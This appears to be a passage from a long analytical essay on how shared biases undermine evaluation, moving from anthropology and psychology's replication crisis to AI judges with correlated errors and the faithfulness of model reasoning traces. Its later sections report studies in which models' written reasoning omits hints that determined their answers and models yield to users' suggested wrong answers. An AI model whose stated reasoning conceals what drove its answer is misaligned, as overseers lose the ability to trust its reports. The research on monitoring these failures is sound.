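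The circularity is less of a problem than it looks if either everyone has the bias or nobody does. Suppose that both possibilities start out equally likely, and that a study would report the bias 80% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive report, the probability that the bias exists is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%. The bias itself may have led the researchers to their result, but only if it exists. In that case, we can't learn from the study how common or how strong the bias is. The circularity is a more serious problem when the researchers might have a bias that the people they studied lack, which is roughly what Mugg and Khalidi alleged about the inherence heuristic.

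According to Mugg and Khalidi, the problem arises for biases that affect scientific reasoning, are hard to avoid, and occur in situations like the researchers' own. Neglect of base rates (how common something is) doesn't usually meet these conditions, because researchers can correct for it once they remember it. Biases in how people explain things are more likely to meet them. They also say that reviewers and editors catch an author's mistakes only if they don't share her blind spots.

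### The Azande and the poison oracle

In the late 1920s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who shared a method of inquiry that most of his readers would reject. His book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic Among the Azande* (1937) describes their beliefs. The Azande knew that termites eat the supports of a granary, and that people sit under granaries to escape the heat. When a granary collapsed on someone, they cited witchcraft to explain why it fell just when that person was underneath.

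The Azande used a poison oracle for important questions. They gave poison to a chicken and said beforehand what its death would mean. Then they tested a second chicken with the meanings reversed, so a verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. Even with this check, if the poison killed half of all chickens at random, chance alone would produce a "confirmed" verdict in half of all double tests. The Azande could explain the remaining tests by saying that someone had gathered the wrong poison, broken a taboo or used witchcraft to interfere. Each explanation made sense given their other beliefs, and together the explanations meant that no result could count against the oracle.

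Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned very well within their system of beliefs but had no way of thinking outside it. He saw a contradiction in those beliefs. The Azande believed that a witch's sons inherit his witchcraft, and the men of a clan are all related through the male line, so one proven witch should make every man in his clan a witch. They saw the point of this argument but did not accept the conclusion, and had little interest in the theoretical problem. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle while he lived there, and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

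The philosopher Peter Winch challenged Evans-Pritchard in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). Evans-Pritchard had said that scientific ideas agree with reality and ideas about witchcraft don't. Winch replied that the meaning of "agreeing with reality" depends on the practice in which people use the phrase, and that the Azande did not treat the oracle as a scientific hypothesis. Their rituals also helped them come to terms with misfortune. In his view, a European who presses Zande beliefs into a contradiction has misunderstood them. Winch still agreed that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of them.

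His warning is useful to evaluators, who can easily mistake the purpose of an answer, as psychologists may have done when students called the feminist bank teller more "probable". But it applies to only part of what the Azande did. They also used the oracle to find out whether a man had committed adultery, and a chief's oracle could settle the case in law. Whether the man had done it was a question of fact, whatever else the ritual meant to the people involved.

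Evaluators can protect their standard in a similar way. If they blame the prompt whenever a model disagrees with them, and praise the model's reasoning whenever it agrees, no answer will count as evidence against the standard.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

The philosopher Helen Longino explains in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists can have this problem too, because data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools, while those who emphasized women's gathering saw them as tools for collecting and preparing plants. The stones alone could not show which interpretation was right, but the disagreement forced both sides to notice what they had assumed.

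If everyone in a community makes the same assumption, nobody has a reason to state it, so nobody criticizes it. Even a careful person may never find it by examining her own thinking. Longino therefore holds that a community is more or less objective depending on how well it criticizes itself.

Longino sets out four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs recognized places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members have to respond, and over time change their beliefs when the critics have a good case. Critics and defenders also need some shared standards, or neither can show the other to be wrong. Finally, intellectual authority should be shared equally enough that a view doesn't win because powerful people hold it. She later called this "tempered" equality, to allow for differences in expertise.

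These conditions help with the question that Stich and Nisbett left to politics, because a community that takes its critics seriously is a better choice of expert than one that ignores them. But such a community can still be wrong. It could be open to every objection and never hear the important one, because no member has the background to think of it. Adding evaluators won't help much if they all learned statistics from the same textbook.

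### Small samples and flexible analysis in psychology

For decades, research psychologists accepted faulty rules about evidence. They usually called a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. Many of them also trusted a significant result from a small experiment. But small experiments have little power, which is the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect in psychology, an experiment with 20 people in each group will detect it only about one time in three. Raising the chance to 80% takes 64 people in each group.

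Jacob Cohen, a psychologist and statistician (not the philosopher), noticed the problem by doing this calculation for other people's work. In 1962 he reported on 70 articles from one volume of a leading journal, and found an average power of 48% for medium-sized effects. At that rate, researchers who were right about every effect would still fail to get a significant result in about half of their experiments. Yet in 1959 Theodore Sterling had found that 286 of the 294 articles using significance tests in four psychology journals reported a significant result. The surveys covered different journals, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have found ways to turn them into successes.

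In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman showed that even the specialists whom a student would have asked had the wrong intuitions about replication. They asked psychologists, some of them at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result (a test score, z, of 2.23), and to estimate the chance that a new group of 10 would also give one. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first result suggested, halving the number of people lowers the expected score to 2.23/√2 = 1.58. A significant result in the expected direction requires 1.645, so the chance is just under a half. The median answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

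Little changed after Cohen's survey. In 1989, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed the same journal and found that median statistical power had fallen from 46% in 1960 to 37% in 1984. Only 2 of the 64 experiments they examined mentioned power.

The other faulty rule was that researchers could decide how to analyse their data after seeing it. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments in which there was no real effect, and counted how often a researcher could still report a significant one:

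| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the planned test | 5% |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or average them | 9.5% |
| Choose whether and how to take participants' sex into account | 11.7% |
| Choose which of three experimental conditions to report | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

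Each choice in an analysis can add to the risk of a false positive. Someone who runs three independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% risk of getting at least one. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who tries a model with several prompts and scoring rules and reports the combination that suits her. To show how far this could go, Simmons and his colleagues used such methods in a study of 20 students and got a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

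Many psychologists considered these practices acceptable. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in 2012. About two-thirds admitted that they had not reported every outcome they measured, and more than half had decided whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. Those who admitted to a practice generally thought it was defensible. The rule passed Goodman's test because it matched both what these psychologists did and what they were willing to approve.

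Psychologists finally noticed the faulty rule when it led to a conclusion that hardly anyone could accept. In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one, students guessed where a computer would later place an erotic picture and were right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bem's methods were much like those of his colleagues, and a leading journal accepted the paper. Either people could see the future or the usual methods could produce seemingly good evidence for a false claim. Most psychologists preferred the second explanation. They examined the argument closely because they rejected its conclusion, as people do with an argument they think a stranger wrote.

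In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some of the repeats differed from the originals in important ways. A single failure also doesn't prove that an effect is unreal. But the smaller effects are what we would expect if journals had mostly published the lucky results of small experiments.

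The half-century this took is harder to explain. Invisibility, in Longino's sense, can't be the whole reason, since critics had described the problem in the field's own journals, though they got little response. Most of the reviewers and editors who could have insisted on larger samples had built their own careers on small ones. Larger samples took more time and money, and a researcher who used them might publish less than her rivals. The methods also looked more reliable than they were, because nearly every published experiment seemed to have succeeded. Repeat studies could have corrected that impression, but a survey published in 2012 estimated that only about 1% of psychology articles were replications.

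Knowing about the error did not keep even Kahneman from making it. He and Tversky had warned their colleagues against putting too much faith in small studies, but he did so himself forty years later when he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, as he admitted in 2017.

Some journals now publish registered reports, which reviewers accept on the basis of the question and the method before anyone has collected the data. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, which would explain part of the difference. But reviewers of registered reports also could not judge a method by whether it had produced the result they expected.

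## What happens when a model shares its evaluators' errors

For decades, reviewers of psychology papers missed the weakness of small experiments because they trusted such experiments themselves. Similarly, people who evaluate language models may prefer a model that shares their mistakes to one that reasons better. How serious this problem is depends on how many of a model's errors its evaluators share, which several experiments from 2026 help estimate.

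### A simple model of flagged errors

Suppose that evaluators read many of a model's answers and flag those they think are wrong. Let e be the share of answers that really are wrong, and s the share of those errors that the evaluators would also make and so never flag. They detect a proportion d of the other errors, and they wrongly flag a proportion f of the correct answers. Then

rate of flagged errors = e(1 − s)d + (1 − e)f

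Here are two invented models, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05:

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A (e = 0.20, s = 0.8) | Model B (e = 0.10, s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Errors the evaluators share | 160 | 20 |
| Other errors, flagged | 36 of 40 | 72 of 80 |
| Correct answers, flagged | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| All flagged answers | 76 (7.6%) | 117 (11.7%) |

Model A makes twice as many errors as model B, but the evaluators flag it only about two-thirds as often. With these figures, A looks better than B whenever the evaluators share more than about 57% of A's errors. If they share more than about 94%, additional errors lower the rate at which they flag A, because they are then less likely to flag a wrong answer than a correct one.

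The formula probably understates the problem because it assumes that evaluators are equally likely to reject any correct answer. On a question they get wrong themselves, they will often reject the correct answer, just as the evaluator who counted recoveries rejected the comparison of rates. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the evaluators are wrong about the 160 on which A shares their errors. Model B makes the evaluators' mistake on 20 of those and answers the other 140 correctly. If the evaluators reject all 140, they flag 250 of B's answers and still only 76 of A's.

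Repeating the evaluation doesn't help much either. If A's developer corrects every real error that the evaluators flag, 164 errors remain, and the evaluators share 160 of them.

An AI judge can rate a less accurate model above a more accurate one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. Across nine judges, a model scored higher when its mistakes resembled the judge's, even after the researchers controlled for the model's accuracy.

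### Why more evaluators may not help

A majority vote is a natural way to correct individual mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if judges err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right. With eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

The result reverses when each judge is more likely to be wrong. If each of the eleven is right 40% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

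Σ C(11, i) × 0.4^i × 0.6^(11−i), for i from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.25

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of 11. With 101 judges the chance falls to about 2%. Evaluators don't have to be bad at their work for this to happen. They may be right about most questions and still be wrong, most of them, about regression to the mean, and on those questions a larger panel only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

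Real judges also don't err independently. Averaging k independent judgments divides their random variation by k. If the errors of each pair correlate at r, the variation shrinks only as much as it would with

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven companies. When they chose the better of two answers, their errors correlated at 0.44 on average, so the nine counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. However many judges we add at that correlation, they can never count as more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

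Kohli also had the nine judges decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

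Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six independent judges, which is why a panel of people, or one whose members reason in different ways, should do better than one whose members reason alike. But the estimate leaves out the mistakes that most people make, which matter most here, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong only if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

### How far human and machine errors overlap

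Some overlap is bound to occur by chance. If two solvers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Goel and colleagues describe a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If these two solvers matched on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure and found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. But they compared models with each other, and the share s in the formula depends on how a model's mistakes compare with people's.

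Early results suggested that only a minority of models' errors were human-like. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks from psychology, including the Linda problem and the selection task, and repeated each task ten times. They counted a wrong answer as human-like if it showed the bias that the task was designed to reveal. GPT-4 gave human-like wrong answers 4.2% of the time and other wrong answers 15.0% of the time, so only about a fifth of its errors were human-like. Claude 2 had the highest proportion, at just over a third. Many of the other errors were plainly illogical. For instance, Google's Bard concluded in its explanation that two cards had to be turned over but named only one in its answer.

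These models are long out of date, and their mistakes may have been typical of only one stage in the development of language models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who gave trick questions to successive OpenAI models. The oldest models gave odd answers, later ones made the same kinds of mistakes as people, and the newest ones tested were mostly correct.

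People and models resemble each other much more closely on everyday questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models. In one scenario, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". Overall, people were right 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best fitted theirs, was right 61% of the time and had trouble with largely the same types of question (a correlation of 0.89).

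Details that shouldn't matter affected the answers of both people and models. When a question about soup was changed to be about coffee, 79% of people recognized that it would cool, but when it was changed to stew, fewer than 1% did. If a question has only two options and an evaluator and a model both get it wrong, they have chosen the same answer, so she would accept the model's answer if she relied on her own first one.

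Carelessness doesn't explain most of these errors, since people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again. But some people may have read the questions differently from the researchers. Someone who pictures a cook making stew might assume the pot goes on the stove, and would give that answer every time.

The strongest models repeated fewer human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and their answers resembled people's less closely. But we can't infer s for those models from this, because a model may avoid nearly all the mistakes people make while the few it still makes are mostly human ones.

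*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) comes closer to measuring s. In its experiment, 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two explanations connected them better. People's answers were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on the questions it got wrong. A typical participant would therefore have agreed with about 52% of R1's errors, even though only 21% of people's answers were wrong overall.

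The estimate that s is about a half is rough. Arthur's averages imply that R1 got only about 17 of the 160 questions wrong, and people who guessed would also agree with half of its errors. The participants had been told to answer as quickly as they could, whereas an evaluator can take her time. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case the people who shared the model's supposed errors were right, and so was the model.

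The overlap in errors is smaller on abstract puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared answers from more than 1,700 people with those of two models, one of which they ran at three levels of effort. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Puzzle difficulty for people correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models (0.30 to 0.34). Correlations among the models were higher (0.49 to 0.82).

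People and models made similar errors. LeGris and colleagues searched for short computer programs that reproduced each wrong answer, and found them for about half of the answers. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should be red and all the others blue. Many people made the rightmost shape red, following a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The models also tended to use rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. When a model did better than people overall, a classifier trained on the programs could not reliably tell the model's errors from people's.

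An evaluator who has solved such a puzzle will catch a model's wrong answer to it. One who only checks whether the model's rule fits the examples may stop too soon, as the puzzle solvers seem to have done. When their wrong rules fitted some of the examples, those examples were more often the first on the screen than the last. An evaluator might also reject a good answer. In 6.7% of the most accurate model's reproduced errors, the rule fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one. LeGris and colleagues consider such rules arguably just as valid.

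Researchers can use forecasts to compare models with people on questions whose answers nobody knew when the people made their predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges.

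That figure probably exaggerates how much the models' reasoning had in common. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. By this measure, two forecasters working independently would have perfectly correlated errors if they both said 50% every time. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is clearer evidence of a common mistake.

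Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of a forecasting community across five subjects, such as technology and health. For questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns of error correlated at 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. With only five subjects, neither figure is reliable. The community's forecasts were far more accurate than the models', so the forecasters would have disagreed with many of the models' errors.

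### Bias tests on newer models

Many studies test models for human biases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and measuring whether their answers shift as people's do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this for six biases with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, moved the models in the human direction. All seven models leaned the opposite way on four of the other biases. However, each bias had only five test questions, and the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss.

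A model that leans the opposite way from its evaluators is still biased, because its answer depends on something irrelevant. It may have overcorrected when it learned to resist a well-known bias. Evaluators don't share this error, but they can't detect it from a single answer. They would have to ask two versions of the question that differ only in the irrelevant detail, then compare the answers.

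The same is true of a model's sensitivity to order. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models in *CogBias*. The models chose the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The standard judgment biases moved their answers by only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Instructions meant to counteract the biases greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made the judgment biases slightly worse.

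A model's apparent bias also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.1 leaned away from confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) in Kraishan's decision tasks. On one type of problem in *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 revised its conclusions correctly 97% of the time when new information fitted what it had already concluded, but 3.5% when it didn't. On another type, the figures were 96% and 71%. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions about causes, and reports that the models often followed the rules more strictly than people did and mostly did not repeat human biases.

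In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, along with older ones. The models searched small collections of documents about invented people and events, so they could not answer from memory. In one test, Xiao and Yu kept the same documents on the first page of results but changed whether the one supporting the right answer or the one supporting the wrong answer came first. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two GPT-5.6 versions, did so 45.5 points more often. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence in full, its order made no difference to either model.

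A bias test that supplies all the evidence at once could therefore find no bias in either model. During the search, the models also made mistakes for different reasons. Opus 5 often didn't open the document supporting the right answer, but in the 58 trials where it did, it never adopted the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened that document but still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time.

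Xiao and Yu also had a user suggest a wrong answer at the start. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, and its searches found opposing evidence much less often. It did not lower Opus 5's accuracy at all. (Missing responses made it impossible to judge Fable 5 on this test.)

Xiao and Yu didn't compare the models with people. But a mistake of this kind is especially easy to miss, because the person who suggested the answer is often the one who evaluates it. She and the model then share an error the model might never have made on its own. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found a similar effect on probability problems. Adding a user's wrong answer to the question reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 11%, and by 34% when the user also gave a plausible argument taken from another model's wrong answer.

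### Better reasoning or familiar questions?

A model may do well on a classic bias test because it reasons well or because it has read about the test. Avena and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by disguising famous probability puzzles. They tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were nearly perfect on most of the original puzzles, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same puzzles were told with a new story.

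Familiarity can also produce errors. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who wants a car chooses one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows has no car behind it. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which doubles her chance of winning. In Avena and colleagues' version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the one she doesn't want.

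If the contestant's own door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he would have revealed the ordinary one only half of the time. Her door can't hide the ordinary sheep, since that is now in view. The chance that she already has the special sheep is therefore

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

and she should not switch. Several models said that she should. An evaluator who remembers the famous answer could easily agree with them, so knowing the literature on puzzles and biases can itself be a source of shared errors.

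The decision model Jev was always right about the original Linda problem and always wrong about an edited version, but it did not fail every time the wording changed. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested it on 30 more scenarios of the same kind, and 54% of its answers broke the conjunction rule. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. It also always answered three reworded trick questions correctly, although these may have been close enough to the originals for it to recognize.

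Familiarity with a question's wording affects scores on ordinary tests too. When *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from a well-known test of general knowledge, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 points overall and by about 20 points in law and ethics.

But real improvement must explain part of the lower bias scores. Avena and colleagues had reworded the well-known problems in their counterintuitive set to make them hard to recognize. On this set, the models averaged only 0.59, compared with 0.96 on textbook exercises, but ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored 0.84. Models generally did better on it when they could reason step by step, which would help little if they were only remembering answers. In *DERELAB*, longer reasoning nearly removed one model's confirmation bias.

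Longer reasoning did not reduce bias in Kraishan's experiment, perhaps because the questions were management decisions with nothing to calculate. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, though five are too few to be sure of the effect. Familiarity probably accounts for much of the models' near-perfect record on famous problems. Training has also made them better at problems they can work through, but there is less evidence that it has improved their judgment on questions that calculation can't settle.

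### Which errors evaluators miss

The cause of a model's bias gives some indication of whether its evaluators will share it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) names three causes. The first two are human writing, from which models learn biases, and training on people's ratings, which can strengthen those biases because the raters are biased too. Evaluators are likely to share biases from both sources. Like the corrections to model A, the ratings remove the errors that raters notice and leave those they share. The third cause is the design of the models. They process each word using only the words before it, which can make them sensitive to order in ways unrelated to human thinking.

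Evaluators who check should catch most mistakes that look strange to them, such as a slip in arithmetic or an answer that contradicts its own explanation. They are likely to miss a wrong answer that agrees with a strong first impression or with a suggestion they made themselves. They may also miss a wrong rule that fits the first few examples. To catch these errors, an evaluator has to work out the answer before she reads the model's, and even that won't help if her own rule is wrong.

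As models improve, the strange mistakes become rarer, and some of the remaining errors are hard to detect even for evaluators who don't share them. Suppose a strong model is wrong 5% of the time, its evaluators share half of its errors, and the questions are so difficult that the evaluators detect only 30% of the rest. If they still wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, they will flag 5.5% of all answers. They will catch only 15% of the model's errors, and about six in seven of the answers they flag will be correct.

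## What readers can and cannot learn from a model's written reasoning

An evaluator who can't answer a hard question herself can still read the model's reasoning trace to look for a bad step or try to work out how the model reached its answer. Experiments suggest that readers are fairly good at finding bad steps in short traces, but hardly better than chance at working out how the model reached its answer.

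### Why a trace may not record how the answer was produced

When a language model writes its answer, it can use both the original question and the reasoning trace it has just written. Information from the question can therefore reach the answer through the written steps or directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a trace as faithful only if the information that matters goes through the steps. If that information bypasses the steps, they may be a good argument for an answer the model reached in some other way.

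*MicroLens* (2026) describes how a small model, Gemma-3-4B, handled a question whose answer was Canberra. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal states into words, and found that "Canberra" already ranked first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. The written reasoning mentioned Australia only later, so a reader would naturally think the model had first identified the country and then recalled its capital.

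Even when a model works out its answer in the trace, the later part of the trace may not affect that answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. The remaining steps don't change the probability of that answer. Stopping the models at that point shortened their traces by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance.

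The wording of a step doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut reasoning traces off after each step, had the model finish from each cutoff 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the trace twice raised the possibility of an error. The first check had no effect on the model's chance of reaching that answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read such traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible.

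A model's answer often does depend on the steps it writes, though. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal representation of a step it had written so that it stood for something else. On questions that required several facts in a row, the answer changed to match in about 80% of cases, compared with about 55% in a smaller model. How closely the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer therefore depends on the model and the question, and readers can't easily tell from the text.

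### How often traces leave out an influence

Researchers can measure some omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. An AI judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

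A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall, and its results differed most from the judge's when the hint was a professor's opinion. It accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes", and credited 97.3% of these traces. The judge credited only the 53.9% whose reasoning it found to depend on the hint. Many traces probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A reader of such a trace would know that the model had seen the professor's opinion, but not that the opinion had determined the answer.

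Young's hints were also unusually blatant, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged Young's hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% for the less explicit hints in a 2025 study. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler influences on 15 models. They gave each model evidence of a user's preferences, such as her political views, and looked for answers that followed them. All 15 models were less likely to report tailoring an answer when they had to infer the preference from something like emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. They were also less likely to report it when the evidence came from a software tool rather than the user's message.

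Many readers never see the full trace. Young, using a rough keyword count, found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("CoT" means chain of thought), recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of their reasoning. A summary can leave out an influence that the trace included.

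### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each write a trace for 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the first, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. They removed randomness from the models' writing so that any change would come from the deletion.

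An AI judge then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem and the trace up to a "target" sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four would have changed the target if deleted, and participants had to identify it. They also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

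In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The choices were:

| Choice | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A suggestion to understand the components first |

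The correct answer is C. Without it, the model's next sentence began with the question of what to find first. C contains no information about James, but it apparently led the model to go through the facts one at a time. Deleting B made no real difference. B is tempting because it is the only choice that contains the number in the target, but the model could still read that number in the problem.

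Readers can't conclude from this example that they should always ignore facts already in the problem. In another problem, Seattle had 20 sheep and Charleston had four times as many. The model multiplied 20 by 4 in the target sentence. Most participants favoured the sentence about Charleston, but the trace repeated that fact just before the target, so the model didn't need the first copy. The correct choice was the sentence that Seattle has 20 sheep, although that fact was also in the problem.

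Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing, so they seem to have relied on mistaken intuitions about Qwen3.

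Pooling the participants' opinions helped only a little. At least half of them agreed on an answer to 25 of the 50 questions. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of these majority votes as 42% in their summary and 40% in their results, which would be 10 of the 25. Agreement was a poor sign that the participants were right, as it is with any panel whose members make the same mistakes.

The experiment used a narrow definition of influence. If a fact appears twice in a trace, deleting either copy may change nothing, so neither counts as an influence even if the model used both. A deletion could also change the next sentence without affecting the final answer. The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them. Du and colleagues found that steps that greatly changed a model's chance of reaching its answer were less common in responses to easy problems, and that responses to the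 hardest problems nearly always contained at least one. Readers might do better on problems where the model needs its steps.

Still, the participants probably weren't just careless. *ReasoningFlow* found a similar mismatch by another method. Two people separately mapped how the steps of a trace depend on one another, and their maps agreed closely. The researchers then hid earlier steps from a model and measured how much this changed the probabilities of its later words. These measurements predicted the mapped connections little better than assuming that each step relies on the steps nearest to it. So even when people agree on how a written argument fits together, that structure may be a poor guide to what influenced the model.

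### Finding mistakes in short traces

Readers do much better when they only have to check the argument. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems and present its solutions in six formats. They planted one error in some of the solutions and left others correct. Fifty participants, recruited through university courses, then said which step was wrong, if any.

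| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
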